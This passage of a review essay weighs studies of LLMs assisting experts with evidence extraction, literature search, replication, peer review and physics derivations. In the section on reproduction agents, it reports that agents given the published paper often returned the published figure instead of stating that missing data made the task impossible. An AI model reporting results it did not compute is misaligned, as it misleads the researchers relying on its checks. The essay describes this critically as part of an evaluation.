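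The accuracy gain is more doubtful than the time saving. All three authors work for Banting Health AI, the company that built the system. GPT-4o scored the spreadsheets, and the reference answers also came partly from LLMs. GPT-5 chose between or combined the answers of one human annotator and two other models. Human experts agreed with GPT-5 on all 24 randomly chosen items they checked, but reference answers made this way may still favour entries that look like an LLM's. The grader was also told not to penalise extra information unless it was contradictory, misleading or unsafe, which helps long AI entries. The significance test for accuracy treats the 97 tasks as independent, although each coordinator did up to eight of them.

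Twelve coordinators answered a survey afterwards. Eight found the assistance very or extremely helpful, three somewhat helpful and one not very helpful. Eleven were more satisfied than when working by hand, and eleven found the task easier. Ten would probably choose AI again. Eleven also said AI reduced the thinking they had to do, which is welcome when the thinking is tedious but less so if they did less checking as a result.

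A later version of the system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 87.8% on its own, up from 69.6% for the version the coordinators used. But it scored about 85% on eligibility criteria, below the coordinators working by hand.

### Extraction in real systematic reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on extraction. It compared two processes within six ongoing systematic reviews. For 63 studies, Claude (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified it, while a parallel process used only people. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced the data then judged the results.

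| | AI with human verification | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, including missed items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Facts in the papers correctly captured | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Entries made that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study. If that saving held for all 63 studies, the total would be about 43 hours. But Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble tracking time consistently, so the time saving is less certain than the error rates.

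The 63 studies yielded 9,341 data items, or about 148 each. In a typical study, the AI-assisted process therefore made about 13 errors and the human process about 16, with about four major errors in each. The small advantage in accuracy may not hold elsewhere, because the published intervals are about as narrow as if all 9,341 items were independent, and errors tend to cluster in badly reported papers. The more useful result is that saving time did not lead to more major errors.

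Almost everything entered by people working alone, or by an LLM with a human checker, was correct, but both approaches missed more than a tenth of the facts. The LLM with a human checker did slightly better.

Smaller studies also found time savings. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers each extracted data from 90 trial publications. A random half of the tasks came with suggestions from LEADS, an LLM for medical literature. With the suggestions, the average task took 83 seconds instead of 114, and accuracy was 85% instead of 80%. The researchers found the suggestions useful for locating the right passage even when they needed correcting. Two people are too few to show how much the gain varies between researchers.

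*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports a larger saving. Human reviewers took 36 minutes for an extraction, while the model took 27 seconds and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its work. The model agreed with the human reviewer on about 90% of items, but on only 77.5% of statistical results. Either could have been wrong where they disagreed. Statistical results need the most careful check because they are the numbers a meta-analysis combines.

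The quality of the first draft varies a lot with the material. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found a mean accuracy of 73%, and a quarter of the entries on costs were wrong. In that study, wrong entries were about as common as missing and incomplete ones combined, but omissions were the main problem in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025), a benchmark of LLMs on data extraction for meta-analyses. Every model was usually right about what it extracted but left out key information. Prompts written for the task raised the share of information captured by up to 15%.

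An LLM can also serve as one of two independent extractors. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, suggest that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and a second person reconciles the two tables. The two tools they tested scored between 88.8% and 92.2% for precision and recall, but 4% of the extracted data was made up. This method saves less time than having a person verify an LLM's draft, since somebody still extracts everything by hand. But it is better at revealing omissions, because the tables will disagree wherever only the person or only the tool found a fact, though a fact that both missed will still go unnoticed.

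Most of these results come from models that are at least one generation old. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes a planned comparison on 100 trials using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it had no results when it appeared in June 2026. Elicit reports a randomised trial in which 1.0% of its tool's entries were hallucinated, the same rate as for experienced human reviewers. This is the company's own account, and a hallucination rate doesn't include omissions.

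### Asking the LLM to do the checking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only two of 39 planted errors in a test of whether an LLM could also do the checking, which may take most of the remaining time. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran the test in autumn 2024 and reported it in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*. One of them had already extracted data from documents about health and urban planning. They then planted the errors in the data for ten documents and asked Claude to compare the spreadsheet carefully with the originals.

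Many of the planted errors were not subtle. Some publication dates were wrong, some sentences were random, and the contents of some whole rows or columns were swapped, so that one document's findings appeared under another's name. When Claude reviewed the data without planted errors, it suggested 53 minor amendments, of which the researchers thought 12 might add value. Its comments could therefore look like a careful review even though it missed nearly all the serious errors.

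Claude also did badly at extracting from these documents. It was accurate on authors, titles and dates, but on the more complex questions it found 26 relevant passages with one set of instructions and 47 with another, compared with the human reviewer's 206.

These results differ from those of Gartlehner and colleagues partly because the material was different. Gartlehner and colleagues' reviewers wanted defined facts from studies of medical treatments, while Stewart-Evans and colleagues wanted every passage in a document that described a strength or weakness of a policy. Stewart-Evans and colleagues also used deliberately naive prompts, to see what a busy researcher would get by uploading the review's protocol with short instructions. Claude had to check five documents at once, and it might have done better with one document or one question at a time. A newer model might also have done better.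 No human checked for the same 39 errors, so nobody knows how many a colleague would have caught. The result is a good reason to test an LLM with a few planted errors before relying on it as a checker, but it doesn't show much about how current models perform.

### Does low overlap mean a poor search?

Researchers have to find papers before they can extract evidence from them. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared literature searches by experts and LLMs for eight new research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic chose up to 50 papers that mattered most to it. Students who did not know the project gave the same task to mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini.

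The experts chose 194 papers in all. For each model, Hell and colleagues calculated overlap as the number of papers that both the expert and the model chose, divided by the number that either chose. The overlap was 5.4% for Deep Research, 4.3% for ChatGPT-4o and 2.2% for Gemini.

This measure makes the overlap look a little smaller than it was. A paper counted as a match only if the expert and the model had also put it in the same category, such as "recent" or "highly cited". Long lists of extra papers also lower the figure. But the overlap was still small. Deep Research matched only 18 of the experts' 194 choices, or 9%.

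The experts judged 137 of the 157 papers Deep Research found (87%) to be relevant, compared with 62% for ChatGPT-4o and 52% for Gemini. Far more of its papers would probably have been irrelevant if it had simply searched badly.

Low overlap alone is weak evidence of a bad search, because two good searches can share few papers when there are many relevant ones. About 13% of Deep Research's relevant papers were also on the experts' lists. If the experts and Deep Research had both picked at random from the same pool of relevant papers, the experts' lists would have covered about 13% of that pool. The pool would then hold about 1,500 papers, or 185 per project, which is believable for topics such as gravitational waves. Neither picked at random, so this is only a rough estimate.

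The LLMs also seem to have stayed close to the keywords in the project description, while the experts included older foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields. The LLMs had only that description, at most six sentences long, which may not have made clear why those other papers mattered.

A later test on one project, about a theory of the early universe, supports this explanation. In July 2026, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave much more accurate references than the 2025 models had, but its choices were no closer to the expert's. It listed 44 papers, including four of the expert's 14, and ChatGPT-4o had also matched four. Its other 40 references were correct in every detail, whereas among the references from the 2025 models that the experts had not chosen, 64% had at least one wrong detail and 3% were to papers that don't exist.

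The study did not have a second expert search for the same project, and experts can differ a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. On most questions that allowed several answers, no two experts chose the same set. The LLMs' long answers resembled each expert's about as much as the experts' answers resembled one another's. If two physicists would share only 10% of their choices, an overlap of 5% would be unremarkable.

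So the low overlap mostly suggests that the LLMs and the experts searched differently. Even so, the LLMs' search would be a poor replacement for the experts', since it left out over 90% of the papers that the experts considered most important. The experts may have known about some of the relevant papers that only the LLMs listed and left them out as less important.

Al Kalbani and colleagues could measure how many articles a search missed because a published review had already identified the 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume". Without special access, the best of five tools found 42 of them in summer 2026, and all five together found 57. The poor results were largely due to limited access. With a university library login, Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. A researcher who lets an agent search only the open web may blame the model for missing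 papers that were behind a paywall.

Neither search study measured time. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* provides some evidence on the next step, screening, in which reviewers decide which search results to keep. Two participants picked the ten most relevant papers from lists of 100. They took 44% less time and found more of the right papers when an AI system had ranked the list first.

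### Thirteen scientists and a climate assessment

The three tools in the Spanish plume test could summarise papers but did less well at synthesis, which means weighing the papers together and deciding what they show. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. The independent expert gave 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The other, who had led the published review, gave higher scores, especially to Claude Code. Both thought the tools overstated how far the literature agreed, even though the prompt had warned against this.

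*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes experts using an LLM for a harder synthesis. Over five weeks in November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists assessed the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. The evidence about its future is contradictory, and no quick experiment can settle the question. Many of the scientists had led reports for bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but only a minority had published on this topic.

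Google's Gemini drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. Gemini then expanded it into a full draft using a collection of about 1,660 papers, and groups of scientists rewrote the sections. Gemini combined the rewritten sections, and four scientists edited the result. They could edit by hand or ask Gemini to make changes, and they used Gemini for about 80% of revisions. The outline stage used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the later stages used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The finished report was about 8,000 words long.

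Buck and colleagues compared the first full draft with the final report sentence by sentence. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (93.9%) had a counterpart in the final report. But 58.3% of the final report's 288 sentences had no counterpart in the draft and were new work by the scientists.

The 93.9% counts a sentence as surviving if its theme did, even when the scientists changed what it said. For example, one sentence counted as retained even though the draft recommended refining the statistical early warning signals for a collapse of the currents, while the final report recommended moving beyond purely statistical signals because they are prone to false alarms. The scientists also removed a claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents are weakening, and lowered the stated confidence that humans caused the weakening from medium to low. A few sentences like these, left uncorrected,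 would be enough to mislead a government, so the survival rate is a poor measure of how safe the draft was to use.

The 13 scientists spent a total of 46 hours and 33 minutes in the system, about three and a half hours each. They estimated that a comparable assessment without AI would take from 100 to more than 200 hours, which implies a speedup of roughly two to four times. When asked directly about the speedup, seven estimated two to three times, but four estimated more than ten times, which would mean over 465 hours without AI. The wide spread of estimates suggests that they were guessing.

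The logged time is also approximate, because it includes some idle time and leaves out work done outside the system. The sections cited 79 papers, and 46 hours would allow only 35 minutes per paper even with no time spent writing. The scientists must have relied on papers they already knew, reading they did elsewhere, or Gemini's account of the papers. Which of these they relied on affects how to interpret the speedup and how well they could check the text.

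No control group wrote the same assessment without AI, so the study can't give a firm estimate of the speed gain. Other features of the project could also have saved time. The scientists were experienced, they had a shared editor and a ready-made collection of papers, and they stopped before the report had been through peer review. The study also can't show whether AI made the assessment better or worse. Eight of the 13 scientists thought the report was a solid basis that needed only minor polish, but all 13 co-authored the paper with the Google staff who built the system.

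A control group would also have helped show whether Gemini's draft narrowed the scientists' thinking. Four felt the draft had anchored them, three disagreed and the rest were neutral. The scientists did find evidence the draft had missed, including measurements suggesting that the currents have been more stable than previously thought. A group working without a draft might have found evidence that neither Gemini nor these 13 scientists considered.

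## Does an LLM help experts find errors in other people's research?

Critique means judging whether research is sound and finding its errors. A reader can't check a critique by comparing it with a sentence in the paper, as they could with an extracted fact, because the sentence itself may be wrong.

Critiquing research involves at least three tasks. Reproducing a result means rerunning the original code on the original data to check whether it gives the published numbers. Spotting an error means noticing that the data, code or reasoning is wrong. Judging importance means deciding whether an error changes the conclusion and whether the study matters. Doing one of these well doesn't guarantee doing the others well. For example, if an economist's code accidentally drops half the sample, rerunning it will still reproduce the published table.

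### A trial with 288 researchers

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of reproduction and error-spotting. At seven events between February and November 2024, 288 researchers, ranging from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams, mostly of three. Each team had seven hours with a published study in economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. The organisers knew of coding errors in the studies but had not made them public.

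Each team was randomly assigned to one of three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use any AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They were not supposed to read the article, data or code themselves, and they could run only code that ChatGPT gave them. ChatGPT used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models at the time.

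The teams had to reproduce a few key results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). An error counted as major if it could affect the claims under test, for example by changing how the main variable was defined. A good robustness check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method was valid.

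| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
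| Ran at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Ran two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

The times cover only the teams that succeeded, so they make the AI-led teams look better than they were. Those teams did worse than the others on almost every measure. The AI-assisted teams matched the human-only teams on reproduction and robustness checks, but found fewer than half as many major errors. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the teams' skills and software, the gap was about one major error per team (interval 0.3 to 1.7).

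ChatGPT may not have made people worse at finding major errors. Without the adjustment, the gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.006 with it). The number of major errors found also varied a lot between human-only teams, and those using the statistics program Stata did especially well, so a few teams with long lists of errors probably raised the human-only average. The AI-assisted teams missed only four percentage points more of the known errors than the human-only teams did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

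Finding the errors was hard. By that measure, the teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average, and the regression implies that even the human-only teams missed nearly 80%.

The trial is better evidence that ChatGPT didn't help much than that it did harm, though it can't rule out a modest time saving. The published averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval for the effect on reproduction time of 22 minutes faster with ChatGPT to 45 minutes slower.

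### Why ChatGPT didn't help the teams

AI assistance could do little to raise the reproduction rate. The organisers had already reproduced every selected result with minor changes, such as correcting file paths, and 94% of the teams working without AI reproduced theirs.

There was far more room for improvement in finding errors, but ChatGPT mostly helped with other tasks. In focus groups, AI-assisted participants said they used it for small jobs such as writing routine code and finding files, while they kept control of the main ideas. Delegating these jobs saves typing, but it doesn't reveal that the regression in the code differs from the one in the article. The AI-assisted teams trailed the human-only teams most clearly on errors in the regression analysis, though even that difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The two groups did equally well on errors in preparing the data.

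Another possible explanation is that prompting took time away from reading the code. But among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The differences were not statistically significant, however, and the teams that prompted more may have been more motivated.

Effort may also have differed between the teams. Participants became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well their team did, so they didn't have to work hard for the reward. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers with strong coding skills may have tried harder in the human-only teams, while teams with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. If so, the trial measured a real effect of having an LLM, but the effect might be smaller when a researcher's reputation depends on finding the error.

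Participants on the AI-led teams described long debugging loops, hallucinated reasoning and a model that could take in only part of a long text at once. ChatGPT could run Python itself, but the original code was in Stata or R. Still, a 37% success rate has some value where the alternative is no check at all. Reproducing a study costs about $365 on average across ten leading economics journals, according to Brodeur and colleagues.

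### What newer agents can reproduce

Coding agents have since become much better at running other people's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with no human help. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for Codex, using GPT-5.3, were 62.1% and 35.8%.

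Much of the difference came from repairing code that no longer ran. Claude Code always worked around missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

Alizadeh and colleagues chose results that people could reproduce, so these figures don't measure how much of social science is reproducible. Brodeur and colleagues also chose results they could reproduce themselves, which makes a rough comparison possible. Although the two studies used different papers, the increase from 37% to 78% is probably due to better tools.

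The agents were worse at recognising impossible tasks when they had the published paper. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten when they had only the available data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% and Codex 90.0%. The agents tended to report the published number instead of saying that they couldn't compute it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but this is a serious flaw in a checker, and a researcher assessing a study will normally have the paper. Giving the agent only the data and code seems safer, even though the paper slightly improved results on the other tasks.

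Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it. Writing new code from the article's description of its methods is a more thorough check. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents did this for 48 papers without seeing the original code or results. The new coefficients had the same sign as the published ones about 85% to 91% of the time for the three agents that did best on this measure. With the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, more than 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original, a distance that researchers often treat as compatible with chance.

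This method could expose mismatches between an article and its code, which were among the errors in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues used an LLM to trace the discrepancies and found that most came from incomplete descriptions of methods in the articles. But the method would also raise many false alarms. Human checkers had already reproduced all of these papers, yet 91% agreement would leave about ten of the average paper's 107 coefficients with the wrong sign.

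Neither study had people working with the agents, so we don't know whether an expert with a 2026 agent finds more errors than one without. Faster reproduction alone would not make a large difference, because the human-only teams spent an average of 82 minutes on it, about a fifth of their seven hours. Any larger gain would have to come from the agent spotting errors itself.

### How many errors can an LLM catch?

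Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and some by deleting it, to see how many of them AI systems would catch. GPT-5.5 caught 71 in June 2026, the most of any single system, for about 30 cents per paper. Different systems caught different errors, and together they caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. As with extraction, these are harder to notice than mistakes in what is written. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was preregistered (its analysis plan was published in advance) and that every measure was reported. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked.

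Litvak relied on Claude for much of the work and only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested error detection on 26 published mathematics and computer science papers. These contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones, and then combines the findings. An automated grader judged whether each error had been found, and one of the researchers audited every grade.

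An LLM may not need to find many errors to outperform human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

However, somebody has to check every error an LLM alleges. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments may have identified genuine flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. If each comment took five minutes to assess, a reviewer would spend more than four hours on each paper.

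In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 system had flagged in published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). The system looked for objective mistakes, which experts can settle fairly easily, so the rate could be much lower for complaints about a study's design.

### Peer reviewers with permission to use LLMs

Kim and colleagues ran a trial at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions, to test what happens when reviewers may use LLMs. One policy banned LLMs, while the other, called permissive, let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish text they had written.

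Authors could insist on the ban. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban, and compared those with the rest.

| | LLMs banned | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Reviewers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
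| Quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Scores, acceptance rates and confidence were almost the same under the two policies. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated them 0.08 points higher. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average paper's reviews under the permissive policy would be rated higher than about 56% of those under the ban.

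Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to follow either one, and compared reviews of the same paper. The permissive policy made reviews about 5.5% longer and had almost no effect on rated quality (−0.007, interval −0.11 to 0.10). This doesn't contradict the first comparison, because the interval includes that comparison's estimate of 0.08.

Even the small gain in rated quality may be partly due to longer reviews. Adjusting for length halved the gain to 0.04, and in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

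The permissive policy in this trial forbade reviewers to ask an LLM for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for points to raise or for a draft of the review, so reviewers who followed it did the critique themselves under both policies. The trial therefore does not show that LLMs make no difference to critique.

Many reviewers did not follow the conference's rules on LLM use. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Among those under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, and 40.7% said they had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. The true rates could be higher, since the survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had caught breaking the rules.

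The two groups differed in how much they used LLMs, but the trial can't isolate the effect of using them for critique. Papers under the permissive policy could also get some of their reviews from people under the ban, which further reduced the difference between the groups. Most importantly, nobody counted the errors reviewers found. The average score could stay the same even if LLMs helped some reviewers find fatal flaws and led others to forgive them.

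The trial does show that a conference can allow limited LLM help of this kind without much effect on its decisions. In the survey, which recorded reviewers' own impressions of their work, 76.3% of those who used LLMs said it saved time, 76.2% said it improved their reviews, and most said they had checked the output carefully.

### Feedback on the reviews themselves

An LLM can also comment on a review before the authors see it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. About half of the 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and only they and the organisers could see it.

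Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of those in the control group. This slightly overstates the effect, because the 27% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly ones the system rated as good enough already. Reviewers revised at least 22% of all the reviews selected for feedback, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

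Two researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% reflects feedback that reviewers had already found worth using. Reviewers adopted only 17.7% of all the suggestions.

Most of the feedback was requests for reviewers to make vague complaints more specific. It was not meant to find errors in the papers, and the designers told the system not to add new criticisms. Occasionally the feedback corrected a misunderstanding. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, the feedback pointed out that the paper already reported this. More specific complaints are easier for authors to answer, and authors wrote replies that were 6% longer. Acceptance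 rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### AI reviews for authors before submission

Google offered PAT to authors shortly before two conference deadlines, in November 2025 for STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, and in January 2026 for ICML 2026. Both pilots used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the test on 29 known errors. Jayaram and colleagues report surveys of 124 authors at STOC and 733 at ICML.

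| Authors' answers | STOC | ICML | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% | Satisfaction |
| It made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% | Satisfaction |
| The feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% | Opinion of accuracy |
| It found a theoretical gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% | Errors reported by authors |
| It led to new experiments | Not reported | 31% | Action reported by authors |

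None of these figures counts errors that an independent expert confirmed. The fourth row comes closest, because an author who spends more than an hour fixing a proof has probably found something wrong with it. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes one author who said a proof was entirely incorrect because of an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

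The satisfaction ratings are less informative, and some of them conflict. Jayaram and colleagues report that 90.7% of ICML authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but the conference's own account, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues), gives 73.3%, based on 869 responses. Google employees helped write both accounts. The surveys were voluntary, and the ICML pilot covered about 4,500 papers, so most authors who used the tool probably didn't answer.

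More than 90% of STOC authors found the feedback helpful, although only 56% thought it was mostly factual. Feedback with errors can still help authors because they know their own proofs well and can often dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while finding a single real bug can save the paper. A reviewer new to the proof may need an hour to see that the same alarm is false. The pilots are therefore better evidence that LLMs help experts check their own work than that they help them check other people's.

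ICML authors reported theoretical gaps three times as often as STOC authors. Jayaram and colleagues attribute this to less rigorous mathematics in machine-learning papers. ICML authors may also have been less able to tell a real gap from a false alarm. Google had also changed the tool between the two pilots.

The pilots had no control group, so some authors might have found the same errors on their own before the deadline. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) included a control group. In June and August 2024, the researchers emailed authors LLM feedback on a random half of 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Over the next month, the feedback led to one more revision for every 200 papers. Few authors revised their papers in any given month, so this was a 12.55% increase.

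The effect seems small compared with the enthusiasm in the pilots, but these authors had not asked for feedback, and many may never have opened the email. The models were also much older. The increase was clearest among authors who were early in their careers or had fewer highly cited papers, and Wang and colleagues found no clear effect among more established authors. Experts may have less to gain from general comments, but they may also be more likely to ignore an unexpected email. As at ICLR, a revision shows that an author responded, but not that the feedback had found an error.

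### Can an LLM tell which errors matter?

The largest body of opinion on this comes from AAAI-26, an AI conference. Its AI reviews arrived during peer review, in late 2025, whereas PAT sent authors feedback before they submitted. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and no recommendation to accept or reject.

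*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, their largest advantage. Respondents also rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). These are all ratings, and nobody confirmed that the errors reported in either kind of review were real.

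Reviewers and committee members saw the AI reviews as an addition to human ones. Of these respondents, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points a human would probably have caught.

When a list mixes fatal flaws with trivial ones, the expert has to sort them. Someone who knows the field may do that quickly, but a reviewer outside their speciality may find it as hard to rank the problems as to find them. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who worked on the ICLR trial, told Stanford HAI that AI is strongest on technical problems that people can check and weaker at judging how new or significant the research is.

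That view is hard to test because experts often disagree about significance. In 2014, NeurIPS had two independent committees judge the same papers, and they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Researchers who plant an error in a paper know what a reviewer should find, but they have no such answer key for whether a paper deserves to be published.

In the AAAI survey, only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Some may have already known about the problems it raised, or thought them too minor to matter. Others may have dismissed valid criticism. To tell these cases apart, an expert would have to check the papers to see which of the alleged errors were real.

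## Does an LLM help experts with derivations and proofs?

A derivation reaches a result through a chain of mathematical or physical steps, each of which must be right. One wrong sign early on usually makes the final answer wrong, whereas a table of trial results with one wrong cell is still mostly correct. Errors in a derivation are also hard to spot, because every later line can follow correctly from the wrong one and an LLM explains a wrong step as fluently as a right one.

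### How errors compound

If a derivation has 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 99.9% reliability per step, it rises to 95%. So a model can get almost every line right and still get the result wrong in about four of ten such derivations.

An expert can improve on this without rereading all 50 lines, because physicists can test a result without repeating the derivation. They check that the units match. They look at limiting cases, where some quantity takes an extreme value and they already know the answer. They also put in numbers and compare the result with a direct computation.

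Each test misses some errors. In relativity, a moving clock runs slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. If someone writes a plus instead of the minus, the formula still has the right units and gives the right answer for a clock at rest. But at half the speed of light, the clock would run 12% fast instead of 13% slow, so a numerical test at that speed exposes the error.

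The timing of tests also matters. Suppose a test catches nine wrong results in ten and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes whatever fails. Testing only the final result raises the chance that the accepted answer is right from 61% to 94%, but each failure sends the model back to the beginning, so the average derivation takes 78 steps of work. Testing after every ten steps raises the chance to 95%, takes an average of 55 steps, and shows roughly where a mistake is.

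These figures assume that the tests are independent of the derivation. Three reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss fewer than 3% if their misses are unrelated, but 30% if shared misunderstandings make them all miss the same errors. Asking the same model to check again may therefore catch few additional errors.

A result that passes every test may still rest on a faulty argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics research, warns that numerical agreement alone doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. This matters more to a physicist who wants to use the argument on another problem than to one who only needs the number.

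### What models can derive alone

By late 2026, the best models rarely made such errors on well-defined problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring speciality would need considerably longer. Many of the problems were variations on published calculations, such as redoing a five-dimensional problem in four dimensions.

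Five agents worked on the problems without human hints, using web search and writing their own scripts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. The open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21.

Small differences in reliability per step can look large in the final scores because errors compound. If every problem took 50 steps, GPT-6 Astra's score would correspond to one uncorrected error in about 2,500 steps, and DeepSeek's to one in about 80. Both would look reliable to someone who checked only a few lines.

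Real errors are less evenly spread than this. Gemini and GLM both used five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem, an error that careful algebra would not have corrected. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the whole set. This was the main reason it scored lower with web search than without it. Opus took the starting data for one problem from a relevant paper instead of using the data given in the question. A reviewer could easily miss that, because the paper was the right one to consult.

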